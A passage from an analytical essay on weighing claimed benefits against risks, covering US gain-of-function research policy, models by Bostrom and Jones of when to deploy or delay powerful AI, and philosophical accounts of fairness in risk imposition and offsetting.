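| No research | 0 | 30,000 | Yes |
| Safer experiments on the same scientific question | 6,000 | 24,000 | Yes |
| The same money spent on a vaccine against many flu strains | 25,000 | 5,000 | No |

The programme would save the same 30,000 lives in every row, but whether it passes depends on the alternative. If the vaccine would save 35,000 lives, the programme's credit would be minus 5,000, and choosing the dangerous programme would lead to more deaths than choosing the vaccine, even if nothing escaped. Lipsitch and Galvani believe this is true of influenza, because safer methods are cheaper and can examine far more variants of a virus.

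The example also shows that a numerical risk estimate can be useful even when the benefit is described only in words. The 20,000 deaths are a break-even point, so supporters who can't forecast the benefit exactly can still be asked whether the research is likely to save over 20,000 more lives than the best alternative would, and why.

Lipsitch and Galvani were sceptical of the two benefits that supporters mentioned most often. The first was better surveillance, since scientists who knew which genetic changes made bird flu spread among mammals could watch for those changes in nature. But the effect of a change depends on the rest of the virus's genes, and changes that mattered in one strain did not have the same effect in another. Samples also arrived too slowly. Between 2008 and 2013, countries reported more than 1,580 outbreaks of dangerous bird flu, involving over five million birds. A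 major public database received only about 1,400 genetic sequences of the main strain in that time, and most were more than eight months old by then.

Even a timely warning may not lead to action. Most live bird markets in China stayed open after another strain, H7N9, had infected people and spread through the air between ferrets. The surveillance benefit therefore requires scientists to identify the right warning sign, somebody to notice it in time, and a government to respond. If each step had a one-in-five chance of success, all three would succeed less than 1% of the time. Gryphon could have estimated this chance with the method it used for accidents, which also depend on a chain of events, though the inputs would have been rough.

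The second claimed benefit was a head start on vaccines. Lipsitch and Galvani reported that vaccine developers had said they did not need such detailed knowledge of how viruses spread. A laboratory can also explore only a few of the ways a virus might change, so a vaccine stockpiled against the laboratory's version might not match the next natural pandemic virus.

### Knowledge with no other source

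Researchers who defend the experiments reply that some questions cannot be answered with safer methods. Lipsitch and Galvani partly agree. They suggest studying isolated pieces of a virus, or seasonal strains to which people already have some immunity, but accept that fully understanding how flu spreads among humans will eventually require work with whole viruses.

Gryphon's findings on coronaviruses are better evidence for the defenders. Casagrande concluded that certain gain-of-function methods were critical for creating animals whose illness resembles the human disease, and that researchers need such animals to develop advanced treatments. Other methods were critical for checking the safety of some vaccines and for getting new treatments approved. A ban on all gain-of-function research would have blocked these uses. However, most of these experiments differ from the flu studies that Lipsitch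 and Galvani opposed, so the need for them is little evidence that the flu studies were necessary.

The defenders' argument is also incomplete because an experiment may be the only way to answer a question but not the only way to save the lives at stake. A scientist may have to make a version of a particular bird flu virus that spreads among mammals to find out whether it could, but a government could protect people from bird flu by funding better vaccines instead.

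Before the 2014 pause, the government's rules already allowed funding for such flu experiments only if no safer method could address "the same scientific question". Lipsitch and Galvani wanted the comparison to cover any safer way of achieving the same public health benefit. In *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, Evans (2018) made a similar criticism of later rules, arguing that different experiments can promote the same values. The narrower test favors applicants because they write the question. In the example above, that test would stop at the second row of the table.

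The broader test is also difficult to apply, because somebody must judge whether a hypothetical vaccine programme would succeed. Opponents of an experiment could exaggerate the programme's prospects, just as supporters exaggerate the experiment's, so reviewers would need to hold both forecasts to the same standard. For AI, the equivalent of the vaccine programme may be restricted release, as when Anthropic gave Mythos to selected defenders.

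### What applicants have had to show since 2017

The government issued guidance in 2017 that drew on NSABB's work. That December, its health department turned the guidance into funding rules, ending the pause. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* reproduces the guidance's principles. A project had to be scientifically sound, and its potential benefits to society had to justify its potential risks. It also had to have no "feasible, equally efficacious" alternative that would address the same question with less risk.

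The words "equally efficacious" weakened the test, because a safer method that would provide 90% of the knowledge would not rule out the dangerous one. Reviewers could still reject the dangerous project when they weighed its benefits against its risks, provided they counted only the remaining 10% of the knowledge as its benefit.

In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy, due to take effect a year later. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that more studies would need special review, though fewer than under an earlier proposal. For the riskiest work, applicants and their institutions had to assess the risks and benefits and write a plan to reduce the risks. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus but was disappointed that the government would not give the public detailed information about risky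 research. Without that information, outsiders can't check a claimed benefit or suggest a safer way to get it.

President Trump's executive order of May 2025 stopped this policy almost as soon as it was due to start. The order suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written new rules, so most applicants could not regain funding even with a well-supported claim of benefits. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that several experts found the wording too vague and feared it would stop fairly safe studies with large potential benefits. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order.

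The replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, appeared in July 2026. It bans federal funding for experiments that meet its definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. If a project might come close to that definition, the applicant must analyse its risks and benefits with a committee at their own institution before applying. A project that the funder is seriously considering then needs a full assessment and a plan to change the experiment so that it stays outside the ban. A single federal review body, whose members must have no conflicts of interest, makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.

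The ban may not be a fixed limit, because a claimed benefit could help decide whether it applies at all. Research counts as dangerous only if it could have seriously harmful consequences for society. A footnote to this definition calls for weighing those consequences against any contribution to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines. The policy sets no threshold for how large or likely the contribution must be.

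Urgent projects can get a faster review, usually within 30 days, if they respond to a declared emergency or are critical to national security. The head of the funding agency may request one only if the potential benefits exceed the potential risks, so an official has to reach a view on the review's main question before the independent reviewers have considered it.

The 2026 policy also drops the explicit safer-alternative test, so applicants no longer have to show that no other method would work. The changes it requires to experiments may still push them towards safer designs. The policy does not require anyone to check afterwards whether a promised benefit arrived, although researchers who fail to report dangerous work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The review body writes its own criteria, so it could restore the test and set a standard of evidence for benefits,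 as drug regulators do.

Reactions to the policy repeated the old disagreement. The American Society for Microbiology, now called ASM, says in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that shutting down broad categories of research will weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather invest in safer facilities and training than take "the risk of prohibiting research". A ban can certainly lead to deaths, but ASM's warning also claims a benefit without quantifying it. The strength of the warning depends on how much of the lost work safer research could replace.

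Lipsitch thinks the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Funding agencies had until mid-November to explain how they would apply it. In *Immediate* (2026), a list of regulatory changes, Harvard Medical School was still advising its researchers later that month to watch for NIH's instructions. Projects NIH had already identified as potentially dangerous remained paused.

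## The argument that delaying AI costs lives

The American Society for Microbiology warned that banning dangerous virus research could leave people less protected in the next outbreak. Some people make a similar argument about AI on a far larger scale. Disease and ageing kill people every day, and they argue that advanced AI might prevent many of those deaths, so anyone who delays AI to make it safer is choosing to let some people die in the meantime.

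*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) applies this argument to AI far more capable than any human. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on such systems, have warned that if anyone builds one, everyone will die. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, while about 170,000 people already die each day without superintelligence. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering dangerous surgery, and who may be wise to wait for a better surgeon but may die before finding one.

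On this view, leaving an uncertain cure out of a decision amounts to forecasting that its value is zero, which is probably wrong.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) describes what the cures might be. He imagines millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He argues that about one major discovery a year, such as gene editing or mRNA vaccines, drives more than half of the progress in biology, and that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. He notes that the same scientists often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. He adds that many of them could have been made earlier. For example, scientists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR for 25 years before anyone realised that it could edit genes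 in general.

In *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty summarises the hoped-for results, including treatments for nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and an end to most cancers. Amodei calls his predictions guesses and doesn't use them to dismiss the risks, which he describes as "the only thing standing between us" and a fundamentally positive future.

### The break-even sum

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.7%. If AI would have prevented every death, delaying it by a year leads to 60 million deaths. Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people, so each percentage point of extinction risk equals 82 million expected deaths. A year's delay therefore saves lives overall if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points.

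Break-even cut in risk = share of deaths AI would prevent × yearly deaths ÷ world population

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost in a year's delay | Cut in extinction risk needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60 million | 0.7 |
| Half | 30 million | 0.37 |
| One in ten | 6 million | 0.07 |
| One in a hundred | 600,000 | 0.007 |

Someone who thinks another year of safety research would cut the risk from 10% to 9% should wait, even on the most generous assumption about AI's benefits. Someone who thinks it would cut the risk from 1% to 0.9% should wait only if AI would prevent fewer than about one death in seven. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk reduction or the share of deaths AI would prevent, but people who disagree about waiting can at least use this calculation to find which estimate they disagree about.

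The calculation counts every death equally. Many people who die each year are old, and curing their disease might give them ten more years, while extinction would take about 40 years from the average person. If the calculation counted years of life instead of deaths, the threshold would fall from 0.7 points to about 0.2. But if AI could reverse ageing, an 80-year-old would lose as much as a child would by dying, and the threshold would return to 0.7.

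The calculation also leaves out people who haven't been born. Extinction would prevent them from ever living, while a year's delay would not, so anyone who cares about them should accept a delay for a much smaller cut in risk. Other omissions favour speed, because AI might relieve illness and poverty that don't kill, or prevent a war or an engineered pandemic. If a year without AI exposed everyone to an extra 0.1% chance of dying in another catastrophe, the threshold would rise by 0.1 percentage points.

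### Bostrom's model

Bostrom considers only people who are alive today. He assumes that they have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would cut everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, and *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

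(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 97%

If AI raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

"Never" is an easy alternative to beat, so Bostrom's second model lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. The risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a steady rate *r*, so after *t* years it is *p*₀e^(−*rt*). People meanwhile die at a yearly rate *m*₀ of 1/40, and after a successful launch at a rate *m*₁ of 1/1,400. Expected years of life are:

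E(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) ÷ *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) ÷ *m*₁

The first term is the time people live while they wait. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times 1,400 years. The best wait is:

*t** = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the figure in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. An online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results, among others:

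| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Safety research favours an early launch if it is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the work is soon done. A long wait makes sense only when research moves at a moderate pace and the starting risk is high.

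The results are sensitive to the assumptions. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is eight months. If people also value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best wait grows to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best choice is to launch at once. If extra years also matter less to someone who already expects a long life, the best wait is 1.1 years.

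The death rate matters even more. The model assumes a constant rate of 2.5% a year, which gives the right average lifespan but is more than three times the actual rate of 0.7%, so it exaggerates the deaths in a short delay. With the actual rate, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of nearly 12 years instead of eight months. The best wait is somewhere between the two, because today's population would age during the wait and its death rate would rise.

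Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the finished system, then slow down as they run out of easy improvements. He therefore favours building the system quickly and pausing before its full release, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In almost all the scenarios he tested with a starting risk of 20% or more, the best length for this pause was between a few months and a few years. A developer that cited the paper to defend an immediate release would be ignoring this result.

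In another version, researchers don't know the risk but can test for it. The best plan is then to launch sooner if the system keeps passing the tests and later if it keeps failing them. Bostrom adds that testing is valuable only if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

### Replies from Bostrom's critics

Much of the criticism was about the people Bostrom left out. In a comment on the paper, Jan Kulveit objected that besides long and pleasant lives for themselves, people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he wasn't defending his narrow view as the correct one, but that it might form part of a better one. He added that people also care about their parents, whom an earlier launch would help.

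Haggstrom (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks this defence is too easy, because policymakers may read only the case for speed if Bostrom studies it now and postpones the case for caution. Haggstrom also doubts that many people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000, though he offers no survey evidence. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent.

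Another commenter calculated that the omission matters because even a small concern for future generations would make the delay much longer. In the example with a 20% starting risk, people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations would wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%.

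Bostrom notes that his own 2003 work showed that very long delays can be worthwhile for humanity as a whole if they make extinction less likely. On that view, the main danger of waiting is that something else might destroy humanity first. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed that danger against the risk from deploying AGI, and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be rational to take. Binder also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept greater risks.

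### Jones's model

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for becoming richer. Jones is an economist at Stanford University. In his first model, AI makes spending per person grow at a rate *g* for as long as people use it, and each year of use carries a probability δ of killing everyone. They should keep using it until:

value of a year of life ÷ yearly spending per person = *g* ÷ δ

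In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person spends about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about 6 times a year's spending. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, growth is 10 times the risk, and people should use AI until they are rich enough that a year of life is worth 10 times a year's spending. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to their wellbeing, this takes 40 years, and they end up 55 times richer after accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra money loses its value faster, so that wellbeing can't rise above a fixed ceiling, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, growth is only 5 times the risk, and they should never start. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

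His second model treats the risk as a single gamble when people adopt AI, and compares wellbeing with and without it:

highest acceptable risk = 1 − (wellbeing without AI ÷ wellbeing with AI)

| What AI brings if it doesn't kill everyone | Extra money loses value slowly | Faster | Faster still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth a year instead of 2% | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite wealth immediately | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
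| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

Jones considers the first column unappealing because, with slightly different assumptions, people would accept almost certain extinction for infinite wealth. In the other two columns, even infinite wealth justifies an extinction risk of only a few per cent, while halving the death rate justifies more than 25%. Longer life is worth more because it directly offsets the chance of dying, whereas a rich person gains little from more money. The case for deploying a dangerous system therefore depends mostly on its medical benefits, and is much weaker if the developer promises only economic growth.

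Concern for future generations can also raise these limits. When Jones gave the future much more weight and assumed that AI would halve the death rate, the acceptable risk rose to about 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. But he compares adopting AI with never adopting it. If people can wait ten years for a safer system, nearly all those later generations still get longer lives.

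Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling, and that his limits apply only after that. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended Jones's model to include pauses. The results, corrected in August 2025 for a programming error, favour a pause in some cases. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He accepts that many people disagree, and that their view could justify stricter limits.

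### Which benefits need the riskiest system

Deaths count against a delay only if the delayed system would have prevented them and no safer alternative could have. Lipsitch and Galvani applied the same test to virus research. Insilico found the drug candidate rentosertib using AI built for drug discovery, and a pause on more powerful general-purpose models need not stop such research.

Amodei's account suggests that much of the benefit may not require superintelligence. *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, a LessWrong forum post, quotes an interview in which he says, "You don't have to have the full Machine God." He doubted that, in some areas, such a system would be much more effective than 100 million geniuses. In his essay, he explains that cells and animals grow at a fixed speed, that scientists often lack good data, and that clinical trials take years. Extra intelligence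 can help researchers get around some of these limits, but only over time.

Suppose existing AI could cut the time needed to develop a drug from twelve years to seven, and a riskier model could cut it to six. Withholding the riskier model would delay the drug by one year, but a developer that compared that model with a world without AI would claim a delay of six years.

Several commenters told Bostrom that he had neglected other routes to longer life. He had considered what would happen if one succeeded, but he hadn't estimated how likely that was. In his example, if people became confident that medicine would slow ageing by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for a safer superintelligence and lose fewer lives than in ten years at today's death rates. In his replies, he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but noted that progress had been slow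 so far. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which is another reason to pause late instead of now.

### Benefits postponed and benefits lost

Delaying AI usually postpones a cure rather than preventing it. As with slow drug approval, the victims are the people who die during the wait. Suppose a treatment would save a million lives a year for 50 years. If a one-year delay means a million people die who would have been saved, a developer that counts every life the treatment would save as lost to that delay overstates the loss fiftyfold.

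Slow adoption spreads the deaths from a delay over more years but doesn't reduce their number. If AI would lower yearly deaths from 60 million to zero in ten equal steps, postponing every step by a year would add six million deaths in each of ten years, or 60 million in total. The total is smaller if the world can make up some of the lost time, for example because hospitals use the extra year to prepare for trials.

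A delay can also prevent a benefit from ever arriving. Bostrom warns that a temporary pause might become a permanent ban. If AI would otherwise have prevented every death, even a 1% chance of a permanent ban would cause more expected deaths among people alive today than a one-year delay, since under a ban they would all eventually die of ordinary causes. He adds that a pause might come too early and discredit later calls for caution, or push the work into military projects and less careful countries. Computer hardware might also keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances dangerously fast when it ends.

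These are good reasons to plan a pause carefully, with a date or a test result that ends it, but they are weaker reasons against a company holding back one model for three months, because that is unlikely to lead to a permanent ban.

Delay also adds risk, because a laboratory's existing systems could cause harm in the meantime. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares this added risk with how much another month of research would reduce the risk of later development. In its simplest case, the month is worth taking if the reduction is greater than the added risk. That case assumes the laboratory resumes exactly where it left off, but it would probably have more computing power after a pause.

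### If others would build it anyway

Developers often say that a pause would achieve nothing because their rivals would carry on. If so, a pause would also lead to far fewer deaths. Suppose a company pauses for a year while a rival three months behind it releases a comparable system. Patients wait three months instead of twelve. Even if AI would have prevented every death, the pause leads to 15 million deaths instead of 60 million. If the rival is a day behind, it leads to fewer than 200,000.

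The pause also prevents less harm, so pausing alone may still be a poor choice. But the company has to use the same baseline for benefits as for risks, so it can't count a full year of cures if the rival would have supplied nine months of them.

The company might argue that its system should be released first because it is safer than a rival's. This claim about risk needs evidence about both companies' safeguards. A forecast of cures doesn't strengthen the case for going first unless the rival's system would produce fewer cures.

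Amodei writes that market forces make many of AI's benefits seem "inevitable" unless the risks derail everything, while people's actions can greatly change the risks. He gives this as a reason for Anthropic to talk more about risks than benefits. It is also a reason to give any one developer little credit for the benefits, since most of them would arrive without that developer.

Bostrom thinks the leading developer could usefully spend some of its lead on a pause for safety work. The pause would be unlikely to become permanent because it would end when a competitor caught up. A three-month pause would break even if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.2 percentage points, or 0.02 points if AI would prevent a tenth of deaths. This assumes that whether a catastrophe happens depends on the leader's system, not the competitor's. Bostrom warns that leads are short, and were at most a few months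 when he wrote.

However, rivals might also pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two competing states and finds that pausing is in a state's own interest when the risk of catastrophe is high enough. The threshold depends on how far apart the two states are in the race. This doesn't mean governments will pause, because they would have to believe the risk was that high.

Company leaders can also influence their rivals. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, reported in September that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk now backed calls to slow AI down, perhaps for self-serving reasons. If they and their governments agreed to stop together, a year's pause would postpone the benefits by a full year, but it could also achieve far more for safety than one company could alone. The figure of 60 million deaths is a serious objection to a long coordinated pause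 of this kind.

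## Whose benefits may offset whose risks

In Bostrom's model, everyone shares both the danger and the chance of a longer life. But an AI system, unlike most drugs, can endanger people who get nothing from it. Even if a developer has correctly measured the benefit to users, that benefit may not justify the risk to other people.

### Two systems with the same net benefit

Suppose a developer has built two medical systems and can release either one. Whichever it releases would save the lives of 100 of the million patients who use it. One system, an adviser, answers patients' questions, but 40 of them would die because of its wrong answers. The other, a drug designer, makes no such mistakes, but there is a 1% chance that criminals will use it to make a poison that kills 4,000 of the four million people who don't use the system, which also comes to 40 expected deaths.

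| | Adviser | Drug designer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved | 100 patients | 100 patients |
| Expected deaths | 40 patients | 40 non-users |
| Net lives saved | 60 | 60 |
| Change in each patient's risk of death | 60 in a million lower | 100 in a million lower |
| Change in each non-user's risk of death | None | 10 in a million higher |

### The case for counting only the total

*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) describes the usual rule in risk analysis, which is that a risk is acceptable if the total benefits outweigh the total harms, both weighted by probability. By this rule, the adviser and the drug designer are equally good.

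One argument for the rule is that it saves the most lives over many decisions. If a region's expected road deaths are 400 a year without compulsory seat belts and 300 with them, requiring belts will almost certainly save about 100 people a year.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) summarises another argument, from the economist John Harsanyi. He imagined people choosing the rules of a society before they knew who they would be in it, with an equal chance of being anyone. They would choose the rules that gave them the best prospects on average. In the example, choosing either system would cut the risk of death by 12 in a million for someone with an equal chance of being any of the five million people.

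Both arguments are weaker for the drug designer. Road deaths are predictable because there are so many accidents, whereas the drug designer would probably kill nobody but might kill 4,000. Hansson accepts that a rule covering many decisions can average out such differences, but not for a disaster as large as a nuclear war. The non-users also already know they aren't patients, so a bargain they might have made without that knowledge gives them little reason to accept the risk now. The philosopher John Rawls doubted that people would make Harsanyi's bargain. He assumed they couldn't estimate their chances of ending up in any position, and would therefore make the worst position as good as possible.

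### One person's gain and another person's loss

Hansson objects that the usual rule lets a large enough benefit to one person justify any disadvantage to another. In his example, a Swedish factory's value to the country exceeds the harm from its pollution, but the neighbours bear the whole health risk and get only a small share of the money. *So severe and close restraint* explains that critics of cost-benefit analysis think a policy must be justifiable to everyone it affects. The country's extra wealth gives the neighbours little reason to accept becoming ill.

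The best reply is that the people who would gain are individuals too. Hansson imagines a gas leak that a repairman could fix, but he would have a 90% chance of dying. Releasing the gas instead would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse to send the repairman, out of fairness to him. But refusing raises the expected deaths from 0.9 to 10, and the neighbours could also complain of unfairness. Similarly, withholding the drug designer protects the non-users, but 100 patients die as a result.

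An absolute right not to face risks from other people would make ordinary life impossible. If every small risk needed the consent of everyone exposed to it, people could stop each other from driving through town or heating their houses with coal. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of harm must be before imposing it no longer violates someone's rights, and Hansson finds no answer within theories of rights.

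He therefore proposes a right that other considerations can override, and asks when they do. He starts by requiring every risk to bring a greater benefit to the person who bears it. This would ban most driving, so he allows exchanges, in which we each accept the danger from the other's car. People can also exchange different risks. You might live near a factory whose products you never buy, while one of its customers lives near a factory that supplies you.

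Hansson also requires fairness, because a society could give its upper class safe lives and its workers dangerous jobs that leave them only slightly better off than they would be outside society. Under his final rule, people may expose someone to a risk only as part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to that person's advantage.

The adviser passes this test fairly easily, because each patient's own risk of death decreases. The drug designer passes only if the non-users get a fair return, perhaps from other systems whose risks the patients bear. The developer would have to show that this exchange exists, which is much harder than showing a favourable total.

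The rule's main weakness is that a "system" has no clear boundary. A developer could excuse any release by saying that AI as a whole benefits everyone, much as Google's executives defended all of the company's AI together.

### Comparing individual objections

T. M. Scanlon's theory of *contractualism* also avoids adding up benefits. It holds that an action is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, explains that contractualists compare people's objections one at a time. On this view, nobody may kill one person to spare ten million others slight discomfort, because that person's objection is stronger than any one of theirs.

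This is harder to apply when nobody knows who will die. Some philosophers, including Frick (2015) in *Contractualism and social risk*, judge objections *ex ante*, before anyone knows the outcome. They weight each person's objection by the probability that the person will be harmed. Endörfer discusses people who never fly but live under flight paths, where falling aircraft parts might injure them. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of injury, the benefits to a passenger outweigh any one resident's objection.

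Other contractualists judge objections *ex post*, as if the expected outcome had already happened. If ten million people live under the flight paths, about ten will be injured, and their objections count in full even though nobody yet knows who they are. No passenger's convenience outweighs the loss of an arm, so flying would have to stop. This threat to ordinary life is again a strong reason to prefer the ex ante version.

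Both medical systems are acceptable when judged ex ante. Withholding the drug designer would deny each patient a risk reduction of 100 in a million, while releasing it would add only 10 in a million to each non-user's risk. A contractualist who thought causing a death worse than failing to prevent one would reach the opposite conclusion only if they thought it ten times worse. But if the poison threatened only 40,000 people, each would face an extra risk of 1,000 in a million, and their objections would prevail. The expected number of deaths would still be 40, so someone who counted only total deaths would judge the two cases the same.

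Comparing individual objections can also give badly wrong results. Suppose four billion non-users each faced the same extra risk of 10 in a million. The release would cause 40,000 expected deaths to save 100 patients, yet each patient's objection would be ten times as strong as any non-user's. Total harms and benefits therefore have to matter too, especially for risks that could reach much of humanity.

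The ex post version may not prevent this. Endörfer treats a harm as foreseeable only when someone will almost certainly suffer it, and there is a 99% chance that nobody will use the drug designer to make a poison. An ex post contractualist might therefore discount the non-users' objections as well. Some patients will almost certainly die whether or not the developer releases the adviser, so the strongest objections on each side are equal and the contractualist needs another way to decide.

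*Partial aggregation* is a compromise between adding up everyone's benefits and harms and comparing individuals' objections one at a time. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) defines it as the view that many fairly serious harms can together outweigh a more serious one, but trivial harms can't, however many there are. On this view, a developer could count thousands of serious illnesses prevented against a death, but not the minutes that millions of users save on their emails.

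### Preventing harm, compensating for it and doing other good

Some developers argue that their good works make up for their risks. Philosophers have studied similar claims about carbon offsets. John, Askell and Wilkinson, in *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, imagine that Hiroki drops a brick over Gemma's foot. He could prevent the harm by catching the brick. If it lands, he could compensate her by paying her hospital bills. Or he could donate to a charity that protects bricklayers' feet, which might do a great deal of good but would leave Gemma injured and uncompensated.

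Developers can describe all of these as benefits. A filter that stops a model from helping a poisoner prevents harm. A developer that repaid people who lost money to a fraud its model made possible would compensate them. Cures, economic growth and discounts for charities usually count as other good, although a cure may also help some of the people at risk. Cyber defence can also prevent harm. Project Glasswing's repairs, for example, protect many of the same people that a model with strong hacking abilities endangers.

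Defenders of carbon offsets usually say that offsetting prevents harm. The philosopher John Broome argued in 2012 that people who successfully offset all their emissions do no harm by emitting and therefore commit no injustice. Audits suggest most credits fail to offset anything, but Broome's argument concerns offsets that work.

John and colleagues reply that even these harm some people and help others. They cite Broome's own later observation that the weather is chaotic, so emitting carbon in one place and removing it in another changes where and when storms strike decades later. They compare the buyer of an offset to an arsonist who burns down a house with a family inside, then pays for fire safety that saves as many lives elsewhere.

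Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity defended some offsets in *Offsetting and Risk Imposition* (2022), then answered a similar objection in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?* They argue that the test is whether anyone's prospects get worse, judged by the evidence available at the time. If a lottery will select a person for harm by drawing from a bag, shaking the bag probably changes who is selected, but it doesn't raise anyone's chances.

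In one example, Meg's motorboat releases a toxin into a river, and she removes the same amount from that river, which leaves everyone's risk unchanged. Greg pollutes the same river but cleans a different one, so he endangers one town and helps another.

John and colleagues object that leaving each person's risk unchanged can't be enough to make an act permissible. They describe a mercenary who fires into a crowd, then throws the crowd a bulletproof vest that reduces each person's risk by as much as her bullets raised it. She clearly acts wrongly. But she is trying to kill people, which Meg isn't, so the case may show only that nobody can offset intentional killing.

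Most promised benefits of AI resemble Greg's clean-up more than Meg's. The drug designer saves patients and endangers other people, who can tell which group they are in. Software repairs could resemble Meg's clean-up, but only if they arrive in time. Barry and Cullity admit that offsets usually take effect after the emissions. They calculate that a one-year delay matters little for carbon dioxide, which they assume stays in the air for over 1,000 years. With that delay, a lifetime's emissions would result in about four hours of lost life, compared with six months without offsets. A cyberattack may be over in days, so a repair that comes a year later would not help its victims.

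Barry and Cullity also argue that a person who could remove a serious risk can't justify leaving it in place by using the money saved to do more good for others. A developer therefore couldn't justify skipping a safeguard by donating the savings to malaria research. *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged* defends an exception, arguing that helping people who are much worse off can sometimes matter more than compensating victims who remain unfairly privileged. This is plausible when the harm is small and the help is large, but it would be dangerous to let a developer decide which of its victims are privileged enough for the exception to apply.

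#### When good deeds earn no credit

*When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?* (Berkey, 2024) explains a further limit in Barry and Cullity's account, which is that people get no credit for doing what they already owed. If a town has paid a boater to remove toxin from its river, he can't use that work to offset his own pollution. A developer likewise couldn't offset a risk with safeguards that the law already required.

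People also cannot justify their own pollution by preventing someone else's. A man who pays his neighbour to cancel a polluting boat trip, then makes the same trip himself, has merely replaced his neighbour's wrong with his own. A developer does something similar if it defends a dangerous release by saying that customers would otherwise use an equally dangerous rival.

Berkey thinks this second limit is too strict. Suppose the river already contains 1,000 units of toxin, and the boater and Ned would each add 100. Removing 100 units costs $100, and Ned would stay at home for $50. If the boater spends $100 on removal, the river ends up with 1,100 units. If he pays Ned $50 and spends the other $50 on removal, it ends up with 1,050. The second plan is better for the town, but Barry and Cullity's rule forbids it.

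Berkey would allow it as long as the boater spends at least as much as full removal would cost, so that he doesn't profit from Ned's bad intentions. By this reasoning, a developer could take some credit for displacing a dangerous rival but couldn't use the rival as an excuse to spend less on safety.

#### Whether enough good can excuse anything

In *Moral Offsetting* (2019), Foerster considers Jeff, who believes eating meat is wrong but tries to make up for it by giving an extra $200 a year to animal charities. Jeff could donate and also give up meat, so many moral theories still count his meals as wrong. Foerster contrasts him with someone who steps on a bystander's foot because it is the only way to reach five people in danger.

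The developer of the drug designer is like the rescuer if only a general release can save the 100 patients. If giving the drug designer only to vetted hospitals would save them all, the developer is closer to Jeff, because it could do the same good without exposing anyone to the extra risk. Revenue that would pay for other good works helps justify a general release only if the developer has no safer way to fund them, even a less profitable one.

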